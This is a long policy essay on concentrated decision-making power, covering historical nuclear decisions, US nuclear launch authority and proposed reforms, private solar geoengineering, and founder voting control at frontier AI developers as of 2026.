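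Officials disagreed at the time about whether Putin was close to a decision or was using fear to limit Western help for Ukraine, and outsiders still cannot tell. The leaders of China and India spoke against nuclear use, and the United States privately warned Russia of severe consequences. This pressure may have influenced Putin, or he may never have intended to go beyond threats. The retreat from Kherson is consistent with both explanations. A leader gambling for resurrection would have been expected to hold the city, but Putin gave it up, as a leader would who preferred losing it to starting a nuclear war.

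### Truman's halt to atomic bombing, August 1945

Leaders have sometimes used their personal authority to stop an organisation from continuing what it was already doing. President Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final decision on when and where to use the atomic bomb was his. The Federation of American Scientists finds a much smaller role for him in the documents. Groves drafted the July 1945 order for the air force to attack one of four Japanese cities after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Groves later called Truman's part "noninterference".

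Hunt, in *The Atomic Bombs and the End of World War II*, also finds very little evidence that Truman ever made an affirmative decision to bomb. Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* summarises the more controversial argument that he probably thought Hiroshima was a military base, did not learn otherwise until two days after its destruction, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow so soon. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that Truman's Potsdam journal persuaded him that the president had not understood the plans. But even private notes can be self-serving. Truman could also have asked more questions, and he always had the power to prevent the bombings.

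On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. That same day, Truman told his cabinet that atomic bombing would stop. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids".

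Before Truman ordered the halt, several officials had approved a procedure that would keep destroying cities unless someone intervened. Afterwards it could not continue without his consent. The order shows how a single person can make a weapon safer by adding a veto over its use. Truman later kept this veto along with the power to order an attack, and the American system of sole authority grew from that arrangement.

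It is unclear how many lives the order saved. Japan had offered to surrender, with a condition about the emperor, early on 10 August, so Truman had a diplomatic reason to pause as well as a moral one. Conventional bombing continued. Japan accepted American terms on 14 August, before the third bomb would have been ready. A British diplomat recorded that earlier that day, before the news arrived, Truman said he might have to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. His revulsion was probably sincere, but we don't know how long it would have held him back if the war had continued.

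### Reykjavik, 1986

At a summit in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. Their negotiators had spent years arguing over much smaller reductions. According to the American notes, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied they could do that.

Neither country's military had planned for such an offer. Reagan had not asked his Joint Chiefs of Staff to study it, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was alarmed that he had nearly bargained away the weapons protecting Western Europe. Gorbachev had discussed his negotiating position with the Politburo (formerly the Presidium), but he had more room to improvise than an ordinary negotiator. If the two men had reached a deal, the United States Senate could still have blocked the treaty.

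The 1986 Reykjavik talks failed because of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, partly because he believed that a shield would make disarmament safe. His personal convictions brought an extraordinary agreement within reach but also prevented it. Advisers on both sides might have reached a more modest agreement.

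Some historians regard the summit as a reckless improvisation that would have left Western Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces. Others credit it with showing each side how far the other would go. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty banning their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The Senate approved the treaty, which was subject to ordinary inspection procedures. The treaty is better evidence than anything the two leaders said in Reykjavik that personal leadership can lower nuclear risk, though no one can show that it would have failed without the summit.

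### Libya, 2003

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear weapons programme and let foreign inspectors remove the equipment. He did not need the agreement of any Libyan parliament, party or general. If a democratic government had made the same choice, its opposition might have accused it of surrender.

But Gaddafi had much less to give up than 34 years of effort might suggest. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed former officials and scientists, describes the programme in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016). Some employees skipped work because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was so low. The laboratories stood empty when they were supposed to be expanding. Gaddafi had dismantled state institutions that might have challenged him, which left him without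 people who could run a complicated project or tell him how badly it was going.

Gaddafi's motives are disputed. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq earlier that year and the seizure of a ship carrying uranium enrichment parts to Libya. Others point to the cost of sanctions and to negotiations that began well before the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer sees the decision as part of a wider effort to restore relations with the United States and Britain, shaped by Gaddafi's worries about opposition at home and his need to balance factions inside the regime. On this reading, he was responding to people whose support he needed, even though none of them had the formal power to block his decision.

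Rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011 after NATO aircraft attacked his forces. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes lost their regimes and their lives within a decade, and warns that other authoritarian leaders may now have a personal reason to keep theirs. A nuclear-armed Gaddafi might have been more dangerous to his neighbours and his own people. But his decision to give up the programme could still have raised the risk elsewhere if it taught other rulers never to do the same.

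### Private companies and the climate

Solar geoengineering raises a similar question about private individuals. Its best-known form would cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. This might reduce dangerous heat quickly, but it could also change rainfall. If someone maintained a large programme for decades and then stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return within years.

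In 2022 Luke Iseman, co-founder of the small American company Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking the government. Mexico announced in early 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. The company carried on in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their emissions. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities. Its releases have been far too small to affect the climate, since cooling the planet noticeably would take millions of tonnes of material a year.

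Stardust Solutions has more serious ambitions. Yanai Yedvab, a physicist who formerly worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, founded the company with two colleagues to develop its own reflective particle and a way to spread it. The company announced $60 million of new investment in October 2025 and planned its first outdoor tests for 2026. These would release particles inside a modified aircraft rather than into the open air. Stardust says it would deploy the technology only if governments asked it to. That is a sensible promise, but its investors would profit from deployment, so the company has a reason to persuade governments that they need it.

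At the start of 2026, no global treaty clearly prohibited a private company from attempting large-scale geoengineering. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 to discourage it, but their decision is not binding and the United States is not a party. American federal law requires people to report weather modification but not to get approval for it. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans, which a company could avoid by flying somewhere else. Any national government can close its airspace, ground aircraft or prosecute a company based on its territory, so in practice the countries that host an operation have the main power to stop it.

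A founder would therefore find it very hard to change the world's climate in secret or against the wishes of a capable government. The aircraft would have to keep flying, because the particles they release fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and other countries would have time to object. The danger would be greater if one friendly state backed the founder. That state would not need any other country's consent, though everyone else would bear the effects. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since any one of nearly two hundred states could agree to host the project.

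### Why these cases are not a sample

A historian could make the leaders who controlled nuclear weapons look reckless or prudent by choosing different examples. Counting the cases here would not show which view is right, because they are not a random sample. Historians study dramatic decisions for which they have documents, and governments decide which documents to release. Kennedy recorded meetings with his advisers, so people can read how he hesitated, but if Putin hesitated in the autumn of 2022, he may have told nobody.

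Some of the most important evidence also consists of memories recorded long afterwards. When Orlov described the submarine and Bethe described Trinity, both knew how events had ended and how readers would judge their colleagues. Even an honest witness can easily turn a confused moment into a clear decision.

Restraint is especially hard to count because a leader who considers deploying missiles and drops the idea may leave no record, whereas an actual deployment leaves orders, ships and photographs. As an invented example, suppose leaders facing a dangerous choice act half the time and hold back the other half. If records survive for nine in ten of the actions and one in ten of the refusals, 90 percent of the recorded decisions will be actions, and leaders will look far more reckless than they are.

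Another bias makes single leaders look safer, because a crisis that ended in a large nuclear war might leave few historians to study it. The relative size of the two biases is unknown, so counting close calls in the archives cannot establish the yearly probability of a catastrophe under a single leader or a committee.

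## Who can order nuclear use, and proposals to change it

The nuclear authority of today's presidents grew out of the veto that Truman claimed in August 1945 to make the bomb harder to use. The system now exists instead to let a president use nuclear weapons within minutes.

### From a veto to a launch system

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took atomic weapons away from the army and gave them to a civilian commission whose members the president appointed. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the armed forces to have custody of the bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper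 called NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

NSC-30 did not require the president to get anyone else's agreement, but the Quebec Agreement of 1943 had. In it, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither the United States nor Britain would use atomic weapons against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan, so the only foreign veto over American nuclear use was never used. The 1946 Act ended the agreement, and Truman refused to replace it. When he said in 1950 that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration", the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington but obtained only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation if time and circumstances allowed.

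President Dwight Eisenhower loosened control because he feared that a Soviet attack might leave commanders unable to reach him. In 1956 he let air defence units use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not contact him in time. This practice, called pre-delegation, made retaliation more certain but gave more people the ability to start a nuclear war. In 1961 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

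One set of standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In 1968, all the advisers who met President Lyndon Johnson to discuss these orders recommended changing them. He agreed, and also told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

Presidents gradually took back the rest of the authority they had delegated, and the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992. Better communications helped, because a president who can reach the forces quickly has less need to delegate. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* describes how permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use, also helped after the United States introduced them in the 1960s. Until 1997, submarine crews could still physically launch without a code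 from outside.

In 2024 the Defense Department told Congress that new guidance had reaffirmed the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Ending pre-delegation had reduced the number of people who could act alone, which is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it did not restrain the president.

### How an order reaches the weapons

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes up the president and cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the first, officers report an incoming attack and ask for a decision. In the second, the president wants to use nuclear weapons although nobody has fired any at the United States. The equipment and codes are the same, but in the second case there is usually time to ask questions.

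The stages below follow the public accounts by the Federation of American Scientists and the Congressional Research Service. Many details remain secret.

| Stage | What happens | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The president talks to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces | Any of them, but the president can ignore them or decide without them |
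| Authentication | The president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove his identity to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon | Senior officers at the command centre, who can ask for an explanation or refuse an unlawful order |
| Transmission | The command centre sends the forces a coded message of about 150 characters, perhaps within a minute | The same officers and the head of Strategic Command |
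| Execution | Launch crews compare the message with codes in their safes, unlock the missiles and turn their keys | The crews, who know almost nothing about the reason for the order |

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared attack options. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too complicated, so planners simplified it. One former aide compared the result to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain. The president can also ask for a new plan, but planners and lawyers need time to prepare one, especially if it involves many weapons.

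Once the message reaches the forces, a few refusals would probably not stop the attack. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, at least two would still vote to launch 81 percent of the time. The two-vote rule prevents any single crew from launching or blocking a launch on its own. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, so a refusal there might stop that submarine from launching, but it would not affect the rest of the force.

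Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarines need about 15 minutes. A handful of senior officers are therefore the last people who both know the context and could realistically stop an order.

### Launch on warning

Long-range missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half as long. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, and ground radars might confirm it about ten minutes later. Assessing the warning and transmitting an order would also take time, so analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

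Launch on warning means firing the land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. A president can instead wait for the incoming missiles to land, which is called riding out an attack. According to Dumbacher, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive a first attack and still retaliate.

The obvious danger is a false alarm. In November 1979 a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked other sensors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He could not have ordered a launch himself, so it is unclear how close the incident came to war. In 2018 a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents a missile alert, and the state took 38 minutes to send a text message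 correcting it. The military had detected no missile, but the same mistake during a confrontation with North Korea could have been much more alarming.

How much a president should trust a warning depends on how common real attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack would happen once in 10,000 years on average and a convincing false alarm once in a century. About 99 percent of warnings would then be false. If a crisis made a real attack a hundred times as likely, half the warnings would be real. A president who knew this would be very reluctant to launch in peacetime, but might find the same warning persuasive in a crisis, even though it could still easily be wrong.

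According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the current posture reply that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. They also think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. This is reasonable if the president waits when the evidence is poor. But the president alone also decides whether to wait, and he may be frightened and has probably never experienced anything similar.

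### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The laws of war require an attack to be militarily necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. An unprovoked strike on a city would fail these tests. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Federation of American Scientists that he would want to know why if a president suddenly asked for a nuclear strike. He thought it implausible that senior officers would carry out an illegal order.

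Kehler knows the system well, but he was describing how conscientious officers ought to behave, and nobody has tested his prediction. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and changes to the order than to a refusal. Officers are also discouraged from disobeying by the penalties for refusing an order that turns out to have been lawful, which can be up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Feaver adds that officers presume orders from the proper authority are legal.

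Lawyers review the prepared strike options in advance, which makes a grossly unlawful target less likely. But the review may also make an officer less willing to object when the president has no good reason to strike, because the plan already has legal approval.

The duty is weaker still during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave the Federation of American Scientists an example in which a strike would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He thought it could be proportionate if planners could show it would have that effect. Weaver was not very worried about a president going crazy on an ordinary day, but he saw little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

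Officials have sometimes improvised extra safeguards. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour near the end of his presidency, reportedly told military officials to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Schlesinger had no legal power to overrule the president. The account seems to rest largely on later recollections.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took similar steps around the time of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. He reassured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack, and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. He later told Congress in a memo that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that his job was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed.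 By that account, he was insisting on the normal procedure and not claiming a veto.

Either man might have delayed a reckless order, and a delay could have been enough. But if they had blocked one, unelected officials would have taken control of nuclear weapons from an elected president without legal authority. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman call a safeguard that depends on such disobedience unreliable and constitutionally dangerous. A president who expects an officer to refuse can also dismiss that officer first.

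### Other nuclear-armed states

Most nuclear-armed states publish something about who may order nuclear use, but far less about how an order would work. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, publishes no rule.

| Country | Who decides | Who else must agree | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, under published doctrine | Nobody on paper. The defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too, but their exact role is unclear | High for the president's authority, low for the procedure |
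| China | The Communist Party leadership, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | Unknown | Low |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Nobody, though officers must pass on the order and carry it out | High for the authority, moderate for the procedure |
| France | The president | Nobody. The chief of the defence staff sees that the forces carry out the order | High for the authority, low for what happens if the president dies |
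| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs | Other council members, at least in principle. Its voting rules are not public | Moderate |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | Its civilian and military members on paper, and almost certainly the army in practice | Moderate for the rule, low for the practice |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Nobody. A 2022 law provides for a command body to assist him | High for the law, low for the practice |

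A democracy and a personalist dictatorship can have almost the same rule for ordering nuclear use. They differ mainly in how a leader gets into office, who can remove that leader, and whether an adviser can safely object.

Countries with councils are not necessarily safer. India's prime minister chooses the ministers who sit on the political council. Xi has removed several members of the Central Military Commission since 2023, so those who remain have good reason to be careful about opposing him. Pakistan's generals are the most likely to restrain their prime minister, but they might also be the ones pressing for nuclear use.

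North Korea's 2022 law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This discourages enemies from trying to win a war by killing Kim, much as American standing orders before 1968 protected against the loss of the president. But a false report of Kim's death could start a nuclear war without anyone deciding to fight one.

British prime ministers make a comparable decision in private. Each writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so one person's attitude to retaliation could determine whether Britain strikes back, even after that person has died. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

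### The Iran war in 2026

The president's authority to order nuclear use became an active political issue in the United States after American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April President Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the White House, quoted the post in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*, published in the Miami Herald, and argued that the risk of a president ordering nuclear use against another country had never been higher.

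That is a very strong claim, given that Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at at least one in three. The quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons, and Trump may have meant them as a bargaining threat. But a president with sole authority could have carried it out, so other governments had reason to take it seriously.

Later that month Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst, claimed on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at a White House meeting and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, had stopped him. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated this and that the White House called it false. It also notes that the chairman has no formal power to refuse an order. An officer can exceed his powers, so this does not disprove the story, but an unsupported claim is not evidence that Trump wanted to use nuclear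 weapons or that the military would stop him.

Trump has repeatedly denied any such intention. In April he said nobody should ever be allowed to use nuclear weapons, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп исключил ядерный удар и отправку войск в Иран* (2026). In August he called a question about using one on Iran "stupid", as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* reports. On 15 October he said he would not use nuclear weapons there and did not need to, according to Israel National News' *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran*.

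These denials did not end the worry. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported on 1 November that more than 200 organisations wanted Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. The next day, people on both the left and right called on Trump to rule one out after the commentator Tucker Carlson warned that he might consider it, according to *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (Common Dreams, 2026). Trump had already ruled it out more than once, but under sole authority such a promise does not bind the president who makes it or anyone else.

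### The case for sole authority

Truman's reason for taking control is still a good one. Voters elect the president but not generals or cabinet members, so giving an official a veto would let someone unelected overrule an elected president. Sole control also makes responsibility clear, since a president cannot blame a committee for the decision. But accountability matters less if the decision destroys the society that would have held the president to account.

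The argument about retaliation is stronger. If two people had to agree and an enemy killed one of them or cut off their communications, the United States might be unable to respond, and an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to attack. If each official had an independent 90 percent chance of being reachable during a surprise attack, both would be reachable only 81 percent of the time.

Naming substitutes would solve most of this problem. If any of three people could give the second approval, and each was reachable 90 percent of the time, at least one would be reachable 99.9 percent of the time. But while a longer list makes retaliation more dependable, it also tends to make the second approval easier to get, because the president has more chances to find someone who agrees.

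The Federation of American Scientists reviewed the main proposals and concluded that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, which it regards as a reason to abolish them. Its objections to giving a second person a veto are convincing when missiles are on their way, but less so for first use, because the president then chooses when to act and can usually take an hour or a day to get someone's agreement. The main exception is a strike to destroy weapons that an enemy is about to fire, where delay might lead to many deaths but the intelligence might also be wrong.

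A reform can therefore change the rule for first use without changing the rule for responding to a nuclear attack. Members of Congress and analysts who want changes mostly accept this distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Congressional approval for first use

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in January 2025. The bill would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, according to the text quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*. The restriction would cover first strikes during a war as well as those that would start one. Under such a law, Truman would have needed a vote in Congress before bombing Hiroshima, at a time when hardly any members knew the bomb existed.

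The bill treats a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. It is unclear whether missiles still in flight would count. If they did not, the bill would also ban launch on warning, which goes well beyond what its title suggests. The president could also bypass Congress if the two officials, who owe their jobs to the president, confirmed an attack that had not happened.

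Asking Congress for approval could take days and would warn the enemy. Requiring approval would also weaken the threat to use nuclear weapons if, for example, Russia were overrunning a NATO ally with conventional forces. Supporters of the requirement can reply that a threat Congress would refuse to authorise was never very credible, although an enemy might still have feared that the president would carry it out alone.

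Whether Congress can restrict the president's use of nuclear weapons is seriously disputed, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and control spending but puts the president in command of the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that restricting a president's choice of weapons during a war would be especially hard to defend. The spending ban is an attempt to use Congress's most secure power, its control of spending.

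Members of Congress are not the president's appointees, but many of them depend on the president's supporters, and the votes on the Iran war show how much this can matter. In June 2026 both chambers directed Trump to withdraw American forces, the first time they had agreed on such a measure since the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Trump ignored the resolution, which had no force of law (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). The White House disputed its validity. The Senate narrowly rejected similar resolutions in September and again on 19 November, when the vote was 48 to 51 even though Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

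The Markey–Lieu bill would improve on these resolutions by being a law and by reversing the default. A war can continue when Congress is too divided to stop it, but the bill would block a nuclear first strike unless Congress agreed to authorise it. Sirota also argues that the bill would help officers refuse an order that came without proof of authorisation. Checking for that proof is much easier than judging in a few minutes whether an attack is proportionate. A determined president could still claim that the law was unconstitutional, and officers would then have to choose whom to obey.

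The bill has little prospect of becoming law soon. It had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, and no committee hearing, at the time of Common Dreams' opinion article *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Attaching the restriction to a large spending bill would make a veto politically harder, but the president could still refuse to sign.

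### Certification by senior officials

Betts and Waxman would require two certifications before a first strike, one from the defence secretary that the order was valid and one from the attorney general that it was legal. Either official could delegate the task. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would instead have the defence secretary certify both points to Congress.

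This could take less than an hour, much less than a vote in Congress. It would also move the legal judgement from a duty officer to officials with lawyers and political standing, and an officer without the certificates would have a clear reason to wait. The exemption is the weak point. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people could disagree about whether an enemy attack had begun, which might confuse the chain of command at the worst possible time. It also objects that unelected officials would in effect have a veto over the president.

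Certification addresses only part of the danger, because an order to strike can be valid and arguably legal but still a terrible idea. The president also appoints both officials who would certify the order. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening.

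Suppose two officials must certify an order, and each has an even chance of refusing a reckless one. A reckless order then goes ahead 25 percent of the time. If the president can replace anyone who refuses, and up to three people may hold each post in turn, it goes ahead 77 percent of the time. Barring newly appointed or acting officials from certifying would keep most of the benefit, but it would add to the constitutional problem, because Congress would be restricting whom the commander-in-chief could rely on.

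### Mandatory consultation

Mandatory consultation would require the president to hear other people's views but not to follow them. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, have proposed it. Andreasen and Lake want a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is truly imminent. They also suggest that presidents consult a small group of senior cabinet members and legislators whenever possible.

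A secure call might take half an hour, and the president would still make the final decision, so the procedure would have little effect on deterrence and raise little constitutional difficulty. A president could adopt it without Congress, though a successor could drop it just as easily. The exception for declared wars is a drawback, because Weaver thinks existing safeguards are weakest during war. But the United States has fought many wars without declaring them, so the law would still apply to a conflict like the one with Iran.

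Loyalty to the president would be less of a problem than with certification, as long as the group included the opposition's leaders in Congress, whom the president does not choose and cannot remove. But their views would often be predictable, which weakens the benefit of having to explain a decision to them, and a president might dismiss their objections as partisan.

Consultation might correct a president's mistake about civilian deaths or the chance of retaliation, but it would not stop a president who understood the danger and accepted it. It would still let more people know what was about to happen, and some might resign or alert others.

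A less demanding House bill, H.R. 8902, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. The Congressional Research Service lists it among current proposals. Notification a minute before launch would achieve almost nothing, so the value of any such law depends heavily on how much warning it requires.

### No first use

A no-first-use policy rules out using nuclear weapons except in response to a nuclear attack. It covers first strikes in peace or war and does not slow retaliation. The United States has never adopted one, although bills in both chambers of Congress would do so. China officially has such a policy, but Dumbacher notes that it is expanding its arsenal and will probably have about a thousand weapons by 2030.

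The main drawback of no first use is weaker deterrence. Allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep the option of using nuclear weapons against an enemy that does them extreme damage by non-nuclear means. If they lost confidence in American protection, some might build nuclear weapons themselves, which would increase the number of leaders able to start a nuclear war. The Obama and Biden administrations both considered narrowing the role of nuclear weapons, but neither adopted no first use.

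A declared no-first-use policy would not change who decides. The president who announced it or any successor could break it, much as Trump could break his promise not to use nuclear weapons against Iran. Still, planners might stop preparing first-strike options, and officers would be more suspicious of a sudden order. A law that prohibited first use would be harder to ignore, but it would face the same constitutional challenge as the Markey–Lieu bill. Neither version needs approval from the president's appointees, so a president could not satisfy the rule by replacing them with loyalists, though doing so might make the rule easier to break.

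American doctrine seems to be moving in the other direction. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in September 2026 that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options, according to testimony quoted in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). Colby has long argued for limited strikes as an option between doing nothing and destroying a country. An enemy might find the threat of a limited strike more believable, which could prevent a war, but a president might also approve such a strike more readily, especially if overconfident that the enemy would not escalate.

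### Delaying execution

Reforms of first use would not prevent a president from responding to a false alarm. A proposal called "decide under attack" addresses that danger. The president would decide whether to retaliate but order the forces to wait until a set time. If the warning proved false before then, the president could presumably cancel the order. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of its effect on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

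Former defence secretary William Perry and policy analyst Tom Collina would go further by ending launch on warning and taking land-based missiles off alert. They argue that retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an attack. This seems right as long as enough submarines can survive and receive orders. The United States could still lose many of its land-based missiles, and a leader in Moscow who doubted that the submarines would get their orders might be more willing to attack.

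Weaver raises two practical objections to taking the missiles off alert. The missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart properly. And if Russia and the United States had both taken their missiles off alert, each might rush to make them ready in a crisis, with a reason to strike before the other finished. Neither objection applies if a president keeps the missiles on alert but decides in advance not to fire them on warning alone.

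Weaver also argues that launch on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack, when no bombers are on alert and fewer submarines are at sea. Putting bombers on alert and sending more submarines to sea would make the president less dependent on land-based missiles, but an enemy might see it as preparation for war. Feaver suggests missile defences, which would let the president wait while interceptors dealt with the attack. But no existing system could stop a large Russian attack, and Russia and China could respond to such defences by building more missiles.

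A president could delay retaliation without much constitutional difficulty, because the decision would still be the president's. If the delay were built into the equipment, loyal advisers could not easily make the rule meaningless. If it were only a standing instruction, a frightened president could cancel it during the few minutes it was designed for.

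## Who holds the deciding power over frontier AI

Under American policy, only the president can order a nuclear launch, but no comparable rule determines who can release a frontier AI model. The company's chief executive usually makes that decision or leaves it to staff. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever has the most votes chooses the board. A chief executive who also holds those votes has the fullest form of founder control, because nobody inside the company can overrule them for long.

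The table shows who held the deciding power at six leading developers in late November 2026, based on the latest figures for each. The figures for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are about a year old or older and may have changed.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The board, or the Foundation by replacing the board | October 2025 |
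| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes for the others | The board | November 2026 |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half the votes between them | The board | 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg, who is chief executive | May 2026 |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX's June listing | Only Musk, who is SpaceX's chief executive | May 2026 |
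| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with a large majority of the shares | In practice, only Liang, who is chief executive | 2025 |

### Shares with extra votes

A company with dual-class shares sells one-vote shares to the public, while its founders and other insiders keep shares that carry more votes, commonly ten each. A founder who owns all the ten-vote shares needs slightly more than 9 percent of the company to hold a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 60 percent of the votes, according to Westfield's *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Ten votes a share would give him almost exactly that percentage.

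Musk has more votes than Zuckerberg, but he has more money at stake. Before the listing, he held 12.3 percent of SpaceX's one-vote shares and 93.6 percent of its ten-vote shares (investingLive, 2026), which implies that he owned about half the company. In a letter described by Fortune, investors put his equity stake at 42 percent and objected that other shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without a say. Musk's share of the votes could also grow. When other insiders sell ten-vote shares, these become one-vote shares unless Musk buys them, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

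In 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about 25 percent of the votes at his car company, Tesla, before making it a leader in AI and robotics. He called that share "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". By that standard, he has far too much control over SpaceX.

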